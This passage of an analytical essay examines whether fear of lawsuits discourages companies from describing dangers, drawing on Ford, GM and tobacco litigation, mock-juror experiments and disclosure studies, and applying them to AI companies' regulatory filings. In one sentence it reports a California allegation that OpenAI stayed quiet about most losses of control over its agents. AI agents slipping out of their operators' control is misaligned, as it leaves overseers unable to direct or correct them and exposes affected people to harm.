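Later trials gave lawyers firmer grounds for concern. Also in 1973, Edward Ivey, an engineer, estimated in a memo for General Motors (GM) that preventing deaths from fuel fires was worth about $2.20 per new car. Viscusi describes how plaintiffs used the memo in a Georgia case over a burning pickup truck, where the jury awarded $101 million in punitive damages. Jurors repeatedly told an interviewer that "they knew". An appeals court overturned that verdict. In 1999, a California jury that had heard about the same memo awarded $4.8 billion in punitive damages,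 which the judge reduced to about $1 billion. The plaintiffs in that case argued that GM could have moved the fuel tank out of danger for $8.59 a car.

By 2014, GM had told staff in a confidential memo to avoid "judgment words" in reports and presentations, including "defect", "dangerous", "safety", "catastrophic", "cataclysmic" and "apocalyptic". Viscusi suspects that carmakers stopped analyzing risks on paper because juries had punished them for it. An investigator's 315-page report on GM's faulty ignition switches, which could cut the engine and disable the airbags, mentioned no safety studies.

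Viscusi admits that nobody knows whether fear of lawsuits caused this silence. Managers who do not want to pay for repairs also have reason to discourage talk of defects. The list of words still supports the third premise of the liability explanation, that companies know a written description of danger can cost them money, and it shows how far a company will go to control its employees' wording. But GM's policy covered what its staff wrote to one another, and it did not prevent a penalty. NHTSA attached the memo to the 2014 order under which GM paid $35 million for failing to report the ignition defect.

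Contact with a regulator sometimes helped a carmaker. In a Texas seat belt case, an appeals court threw out punitive damages against Ford partly because NHTSA had found similar parts acceptable. Paul Weaver, who prepared Ford's public policy positions from 1978 to 1980, later argued that the company had hurt itself by not telling the public that the Pinto was, in his view, about as safe as its rivals.

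### How tobacco companies became liable for denial

The cigarette makers' worst legal problem came from denying that their products were dangerous. In January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers," in hundreds of newspapers, saying they believed their products were "not injurious to health" and promising to cooperate with public health officials. A year earlier Claude Teague, a chemist at R.J. Reynolds, had reviewed the research and concluded that it tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer.

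The companies also withheld information from the government. In 1963 a committee advising the U.S. Surgeon General was preparing a report on smoking. The tobacco company Brown & Williamson had new research on nicotine and decided not to give it to the committee. The company's top lawyer, Addison Yeaman, wrote privately that July that "nicotine is addictive". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies testified to a House subcommittee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive, and within weeks newspapers had published Yeaman's sentence.

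In *United States v. Philip Morris*, filed in 1999, the Justice Department sued the main tobacco companies under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organized crime that also covers repeated fraud by mail or wire. To prove fraud, the government had to show that the companies intended to deceive people about something important. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case without a jury and ruled in 2006 that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public about disease, addiction and secondhand smoke. She relied heavily on internal papers showing that the companies had known their denials were false.

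The companies argued that petitioning immunity protected their statements to Congress. In 1987, Judge Sarokin had treated cigarette makers' false statements to Congress as protected political speech, but the federal appeals court in Washington rejected the companies' argument in 2009, holding that the immunity does not cover deliberate misrepresentation. A company that knowingly lies to an agency about a danger therefore cannot count on the immunity.

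Kessler ordered the companies to publish corrections and to stop calling cigarettes "light" or "low tar". She could not make them hand over past profits, because the appeals court had ruled that out during the trial. Their largest bill came from a separate 1998 settlement with 46 states, which had sued over the cost of treating sick smokers. The companies agreed to pay at least $206 billion over 25 years.

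Fear of lawsuits helped produce the denials. Kessler found that lawyers had told scientists what research to avoid, checked scientific papers and publicity material, and made baseless claims of attorney-client privilege to keep documents secret. This is stronger evidence for the liability explanation than anything in the AI companies' filings, because it shows lawyers shaping what an industry told the public about danger. But the denials also helped sell cigarettes, so even here it is hard to separate the fear of lawsuits from the desire for sales.

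In 1997 Liggett, the smallest of the major cigarette makers, broke with the other companies by publicly admitting that smoking is addictive and causes cancer, and by handing over documents. Kessler imposed no remedies on Liggett because she found no reasonable likelihood that it would commit further violations. But Liggett made its admission as part of a deal to settle lawsuits by 22 states, so its case does not show what happens to a company that makes such an admission without a settlement.

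### How AI differs

Leaders of AI companies publicly give the kind of warning that tobacco executives kept private. If OpenAI leaves extinction out of a letter to an agency, a plaintiff will struggle to argue that the company hid a danger its chief executive had discussed on television. The tobacco case depended on concealment, and an AI company comes closer to the tobacco companies' position when it keeps quiet about test results or incidents, as California alleges OpenAI did about most of its losses of control over agents.

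Ford provides a small precedent for executives who speak publicly about risk. In 1977, Mother Jones reported that Ford's president, Arjay Miller, had told a Senate subcommittee in 1965 about a crash in which his own car's fuel tank caught fire. When the appeals court set out what Ford's managers knew, it did not mention this testimony and relied instead on crash tests and cost reports about the Pinto.

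The worst harms that AI leaders describe have also not happened. Researchers had compared lung cancer rates in smokers and nonsmokers by 1954, and Ford had punctured fuel tanks in its own tests before it sold a Pinto. Nobody has comparable measurements for human extinction, so a company that tells an agency the risk is small is giving an opinion, which is hard to attack as a lie. Evidence like that in the tobacco cases is more likely to exist for narrower dangers that companies can test, such as AI help with biological weapons.

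Finally, an AI disaster could injure people who never used the product. Cigarette makers argued for decades that smokers had accepted a risk everyone knew about. Warning labels, which Congress required from 1966, strengthened that argument, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that federal labeling law blocked many later failure-to-warn claims. An AI company cannot argue that someone accepted the risk of being poisoned with a toxin that a stranger made with its chatbot. The closest parallel in tobacco is the lawsuit by flight attendants who had breathed secondhand smoke in aircraft cabins, which the companies settled in 1997 by paying $300 million for medical research.

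People who never use a product don't see its warnings, so they depend more on the government to protect them. If an AI company had told an agency about a danger to bystanders, its lawyers could cite the disclosure as evidence of reasonable care, but a jury would still ask what the company had done about the danger.

### What two famous cases leave out

Ford was arguing against a rule, and the tobacco companies concealed what they knew. Neither case involves a company that frankly described a danger to a regulator and later lost more money in court because of it, which is the kind of case AI companies' lawyers would most need to know about.

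Both cases are also well known because damaging documents came to light, so they cannot show how often such documents surface. The size of the legal risk depends on that frequency. The earlier arithmetic assumed a 10 percent chance that a jury would see a statement of danger, which made the added cost $1.1 million. If only one such statement in a thousand reached a jury, the cost would fall to $11,000, too little to influence a large company's drafting.

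A researcher could estimate how often such disclosures appear in later lawsuits by drawing a random sample of old submissions to NHTSA or the FDA, selecting those in which a company described a hazard in its own product, and searching the lawsuit records for them. A matched sample of companies that omitted similar hazards would show whether omitting them worked any better. Settlements would be the hardest to study because their terms often keep the documents confidential.

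## Experiments and statistical studies on liability and disclosure

Experiments can help show how a written risk analysis affects people's judgment of a company, because a researcher can describe the same accident to several groups and mention the analysis to only some of them. The Pinto litigation cannot show how a jury would have treated Ford if its engineers had not written down their reasoning. Accounting researchers have studied whether fear of lawsuits makes companies say less, another link in the liability explanation, by tracking what companies tell investors when legal risk changes.

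### Mock jurors and written risk analyses

In *Corporate risk analysis* (2000), Viscusi asked 489 people eligible for jury service to judge a carmaker that had kept an electrical system design when changing it would have prevented ten expected deaths. The change would have cost $400 per vehicle, or $40 million in total, which is $4 million per life. Participants read that a court had already awarded the victims' families $800,000 in compensation and that the company had since fixed the problem. They then decided whether to add punitive damages, and how much.

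Each group read a different account of how the company had made its decision. In *Punitive Damages*, Viscusi (2002) tested two more accounts on another 206 people. Those two accounts are in the last two rows of the table.

| What participants read about the company | Share favoring punitive damages | Median award |
|---|---|---|
| It thought there might be some risk, but not a significant one, and did no analysis | 85% | $1 million |
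| It weighed the cost against lives valued at $800,000 each | About the same | $3.5 million |
| It weighed the cost against lives valued at $3 million each, the regulator's figure | No lower | $10 million |
| An engineer did an analysis that the company said it never used | 89% | $3 million |
| It did an analysis, and explained that similar ones had led to other safety improvements | 76% | $1 million |

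A written analysis did not make participants more likely to punish the company, but it usually raised the median award. The award was highest when the company used the regulator's value for a life, $3 million, even though using that value meant placing more weight on safety. Viscusi suspects that participants anchored on this figure and thought they had to exceed it to make the company take more care.

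These results support the second premise of the liability explanation for internal memos like Ford's, but they are weaker evidence about warnings in consultation filings. The company in the first row also suspected a danger, and 85 percent of participants wanted to punish it, so Viscusi was comparing a vague awareness of risk with a calculated decision to accept it. A filing that warns about future models is closer to vague awareness, and it contains no price for a life that could anchor an award.

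The earlier arithmetic assumed that a statement of danger adds $10 million to expected punitive damages. That is plausible for a very damaging memo, since the largest gap between Viscusi's medians is $9 million. But courts would probably reduce a real award of $10 million on top of $800,000 in compensation. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of more than about nine times the compensation are constitutional, which would limit this one to about $7.2 million.

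The last row is somewhat more favorable to defendants. When the company explained what its analyses had achieved, the median award returned to $1 million. The share favoring punishment was also nine points lower than in the first row, but the group had little more than 100 people, so that difference could be chance. An AI company that describes a danger together with its safeguards might benefit in the same way.

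### What the experiments leave out

In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* (2000), MacCoun accepted Viscusi's result but doubted that hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was after learning that it happened, explained it. He pointed out that every group knew about the accident, so Viscusi had not shown that hindsight caused the differences between them. Participants may have thought it wrong to trade lives for money. If so, a warning that involves no such trade would offend them less. MacCoun also cautioned that experiments like this can show that a bias exists, but not how large it is in real trials.

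Vidmar (2004), in *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform*, criticized a book of mock-juror experiments by Viscusi and four colleagues, whose research Exxon had largely funded, because the experiments differed from real trials. In one experiment, the trial was described in 13 sentences, 11 of which favored the plaintiff. In another, participants heard how much the plaintiff wanted but no figure from the defense. Vidmar cites other experiments in which a lower figure from the defense reduced the influence of the plaintiff's figure. Viscusi's participants also worked from short summaries and decided alone, while real jurors hear both sides' witnesses and then deliberate.

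Court records suggest that punitive damages are rare. Vidmar and a colleague found that state courts in Florida, one of the country's largest states, averaged about 23 punitive awards a year from 1989 to 1998. Just over 7 percent of these, or fewer than two a year, were in product liability cases. The count leaves out settlements, which can be larger because the defendant fears a punitive award. Even so, a company's lawyers would be wrong to treat 85 percent as the chance that an injury suit ends in punitive damages.

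In ordinary negligence cases, other companies' conduct may matter more than what the defendant wrote. Across four experiments, Jaeger (2021) found that people's judgments of whether behavior was reasonable consistently depended on how others behaved, and never on whether a precaution was worth its cost, which is the test under the Hand formula. If real jurors reason similarly, a plaintiff could hurt an AI company more by showing that its competitors ran a safety test it skipped than by quoting its letter to an agency. These results are compatible with Viscusi's because Jaeger studied judgments about reasonable care, not decisions to punish.

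*Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 199 Americans divided the blame for an injury among the victim, the AI system, its user and the company that deployed it. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. When the researchers then told participants that an AI system cannot legally be at fault, those who had blamed it often moved that share to the victim and the user. In a real case, this could reduce what the company pays. But only about 66 people had blamed the AI, and the experiment did not test whether participants would have judged a company more harshly if it had described the danger beforehand.

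### When companies say less

Companies become more guarded after investors sue them. Rogers and Van Buskirk (2009), in *Shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior*, compared what companies disclosed before and after being sued over their disclosures, using 827 class actions filed between 1996 and 2005. After the suits, companies were less likely to forecast their earnings or hold a conference call about them. Their forecasts covered shorter periods, contained numbers less often, and gave wider ranges when they did. The forecasts' accuracy did not change, so managers had apparently not become worse at forecasting.

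The main weakness is that investors usually sue after something has gone wrong, and a bad year can make managers cautious even without a lawsuit. Rogers and Van Buskirk allowed for changes of chief executive and economy-wide trends, among other things. *Discussion of ‘shareholder litigation and changes in disclosure behavior’* (2009), a commentary in the same journal, accepted that disclosure fell but questioned how to interpret the fall.

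A change in state law makes a better test, because companies do not choose when it happens. *Shareholder litigation and corporate disclosure* (Bourveau, Lou and Wang, 2018) studies derivative suits, in which shareholders sue a company's managers on the company's behalf. Between 1989 and 2005, 23 states began requiring shareholders to ask the board's permission before every such suit. Boards usually refuse, since most of their members are defendants. Earlier research found that these laws cut the number of derivative suits by about a third.

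Bourveau and colleagues estimated the effect on disclosure by subtracting one change from another:

effect = (change at companies under the new law) − (change at other companies over the same years)

The subtraction removes trends that affected both groups. On the main measure, earnings forecasts rose by 12 percent. Companies also made the business discussions in their annual reports about 7 percent longer and filed about 8 percent more voluntary news reports with the SEC. The forecast measure is the logarithm of one plus the number of forecasts, which understates the increase. A typical company went from about 0.82 forecasts a year to 1.06, a rise of 29 percent, or roughly one extra forecast every four years.

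The forecast data cover 30,873 company-years, but the result depends on only the last five states to pass such laws. Fear of lawsuits may also explain only part of the rise. Derivative suits help shareholders control managers, so shareholders who lose that tool may demand more information instead. Disclosure rose most clearly at companies whose institutional investors each held small stakes and so had little other power over managers, which fits this explanation. In a footnote, the researchers suggest that shareholder demand may be the more important cause.

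The 1995 statute that created the safe harbor for forecasts reduced the legal risk of issuing them more directly. Johnson, Kasznik and Nelson (2001), in *The Impact of Securities Litigation Reform on the Disclosure of Forward-Looking Information*, studied 523 computer and drug companies before and after the statute. Afterwards, more of the companies issued earnings and sales forecasts, and the average number of forecasts rose. The increase was larger at companies with a higher risk of being sued, as one would expect if the law had caused it. The forecasts were no less accurate than before.

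The 1995 statute covered the whole country at once, so Johnson and colleagues had no unaffected companies for comparison. The technology boom of the late 1990s also gave computer companies more good news to share. An early SEC staff review found that companies had been reluctant to say much more than before.

### When companies say more

Fear of lawsuits can also lead managers to disclose bad news early. If a company hides bad news and its shares then collapse, investors can claim that it should have told them sooner. An early warning limits the number of people who buy at the inflated price. Skinner (1994), in *Why Firms Voluntarily Disclose Bad-News*, used this reasoning to explain the disclosures of 93 companies listed on Nasdaq between 1981 and 1990. The companies volunteered information about earnings only about once for every ten quarterly announcements. Good-news disclosures tended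 to give a number or range for the year's earnings, while bad-news disclosures tended to describe the current quarter without figures.

Skinner's sample was small, and he did not compare companies before and after a change in the law, so managers may have been protecting their reputations instead. In *To Warn or Not to Warn*, Kasznik and Lev (1995) found a similar pattern among companies about to announce earnings far from what investors expected. Companies with bad news were more likely to speak beforehand, and they gave figures more often when the news was worse. But half of the companies in the study said nothing, so the threat of a lawsuit over silence evidently does not lead every company to disclose.

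Researchers disagree about whether early disclosure protects companies from lawsuits. Bourveau and colleagues cite studies in which releasing bad news early reduced the risk of a suit, and one in which companies that volunteered more information faced more suits.

A 1999 ruling by the Ninth Circuit provides a test more relevant to AI companies because the court's territory includes California. The ruling made securities class actions harder to bring in nine western states. Houston and colleagues (2019) compared 467 companies in those states with an equal number of similar companies elsewhere, over the four years before and after the ruling, according to a summary from the American Accounting Association. The western companies became less likely to issue forecasts after the ruling, then more likely to do so when a later legal change made suits easier again. The researchers concluded that companies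 often disclose information to deter lawsuits. The dot-com crash, which hit California's technology companies hard soon after the ruling, could also explain the drop in forecasts, but the matched companies and the later reversal make that less likely.

Legal risk affects warnings differently from forecasts. Nelson and Pritchard's *Carrot or Stick?* (2016) found that companies more likely to be sued listed more risks, revised the wording more from year to year, and wrote more readably than companies less likely to be sued. These differences narrowed after the SEC made risk factor disclosures compulsory in 2005. Their earlier paper, *Litigation Risk and Voluntary Disclosure* (2007), found that companies added warnings when their legal risk rose but did not remove them when it fell.

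A weakness of these comparisons is that a company likely to face lawsuits may also have a riskier business, and so more to warn about. The finding that companies add warnings as their own legal risk rises is more persuasive, but their business can become riskier at the same time.

Compulsory warnings may also free companies to say other things. Researchers at HKUST, a Hong Kong university, compared companies that had listed risk factors voluntarily before 2005 with companies that started only when the SEC required it (HKUST, 2022). The late starters then issued more statements about the future, and the researchers think managers saw less legal danger in making them. By that reasoning, Anthropic should feel freer to speak now that it has published its S-1. But those statements were about companies' prospects, which managers have commercial reasons to discuss, and they may not have such reasons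 to discuss bioweapons.

### Punishing speech and punishing silence

The discussion of Anthropic's S-1 compared *C*, the expected legal cost of including a warning, with *S*, the expected legal cost of leaving it out. The same comparison applies to any voluntary statement. If other motives stay the same, a change in the law that lowers *C* should produce more statements, and a change that lowers *S* should produce fewer. A change that lowers both could have either effect.

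| Study | Change in legal risk | Cost that probably changed most | What companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Van Buskirk | Investors sued the company over its disclosures | Managers' estimate of *C* rose | Gave fewer and vaguer forecasts |
| Johnson and colleagues | The 1995 statute protected forecasts | *C* fell | Gave more forecasts |
| Bourveau and colleagues | State laws made derivative suits harder | Both fell | Disclosed more good and bad news |
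| Houston and colleagues | The 1999 ruling made class actions harder | *S* fell | Gave fewer forecasts |
| Nelson and Pritchard | The risk of lawsuits rose | *S* rose, because a company without warnings lacks a defense | Added warnings |

The evidence fits this explanation imperfectly. The 1995 statute protected forecasts, but it also made class actions harder to bring in general, as the 1999 ruling did. Yet companies forecast more after the statute and less after the ruling. The claim that one change lowered *C* more and the other lowered *S* more rests mainly on what companies did afterwards. Bourveau and colleagues' results also fit awkwardly. If managers reveal bad news mainly to avoid suits, they should have revealed less of it once suits became harder to bring, but they revealed more.

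The effect of legal liability on disclosure depends on the type of statement. Companies that fear being sued have reason to limit optimistic forecasts, because a forecast that turns out wrong can become the basis of a lawsuit. The same fear leads them to add warnings to investors, which are mostly a defense. A warning in a consultation filing offers little protection against injury suits, because it may never reach the product's users.

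### Shielding doctors' apologies

Doctors have a similar problem, because telling a patient about a mistake can create evidence for a malpractice suit. Most American states have therefore passed apology laws, which stop patients' lawyers from using certain apologies in court. Lawmakers hoped that doctors would apologize more and patients would sue less.

Benjamin McMichael, Lawrence Van Horn and Viscusi tested this in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019), using a national insurer's records of claims against about 90 percent of the doctors in one specialty over eight years. They compared claims in states with and without apology laws. The laws increased both the chance of a lawsuit and the average payment among doctors who did not regularly perform surgery, but made little difference among surgeons.

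One explanation is that an apology can alert a patient to a mistake she had not noticed. Her lawyer cannot use the apology as evidence but can look for other proof. The insurer's records cover lawsuits and payments, not conversations, so the study cannot establish whether the laws made doctors more candid. Many of the laws also protect only expressions of sympathy, not admissions of fault, so a careful doctor still has good reason to say little about what went wrong.

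Apology laws are the closest of these legal changes to the liability explanation because they govern whether a person's own words can be used as evidence. But a doctor's apology can also alert a patient to an injury, which a consultation filing is unlikely to do. The company's risk is mostly that its words will be used as evidence, so a rule excluding them would remove a larger share of its risk than of a doctor's.

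Viscusi has proposed a rule for corporate risk analyses that follow federal methods: a company could show the jury an analysis that supported its decision, but the plaintiff could not introduce it. If one state extended this protection to AI companies' filings, researchers could compare whether companies became more candid there than in other states. The protection would make little difference to a company whose chief executive often talks about danger unless it also covered interviews.

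### From earnings forecasts to AI filings

The securities studies are good evidence for the third premise, that companies know their statements have legal consequences. Managers changed what they voluntarily disclosed when the risk of a lawsuit changed, even when the cause was as technical as a rule about asking a board's permission to sue. AI companies' lawyers very likely pay some attention to similar risks.

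The studies are a poor guide to how much those lawyers would cut from a consultation filing. Investors can check an earnings forecast within months and sue if it misled them, but a warning about catastrophic risk may remain untested for years, and the officials who receive it do not sue. The studies also measure fear of lawsuits by shareholders, while the liability explanation is mainly about lawsuits by injured people. Finally, the safe harbor protects a forecast accompanied by warnings, but no similar rule protects a frank letter to an agency.

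The effects in Bourveau and colleagues' study are also small compared with the changes in OpenAI's letters. OpenAI stopped using the word "catastrophic" within a year, while the state laws changed disclosure by between 7 and 29 percent. The comparison is rough, because one company can change far more than the average of thousands, and the state laws reduced one type of lawsuit by only about a third. It still gives some reason to think that legal risk was not the only cause.

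Nelson and Pritchard's finding that companies keep their warnings is harder to apply to OpenAI, which dropped its warnings while the threat of injury suits was growing. Companies usually add warnings to investor documents as legal risk grows. This contrast is equally consistent with the liability explanation and with OpenAI tailoring its claims to a new government.

Research on AI developers consists more of argument than of measurement. Kierans and colleagues support their case for transparency partly with the example of cybersecurity, where researchers report a flaw privately so that the company can fix it before the public hears about it. This is evidence for telling those who can fix a problem before telling everyone else, and a public filing about an unfixed danger does not have the same advantage.

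*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, predicts that liability will discourage disclosure. It argues that insurers and their customers sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers after an incident, and that they bury investigation findings to avoid creating evidence of negligence. The paper cites evidence of this from cyber insurance and argues that there is no reason to expect AI to be different. If AI companies do the same, most of the lost information would be in investigation reports that they keep secret or never write, and comparing their public filings would not reveal it.
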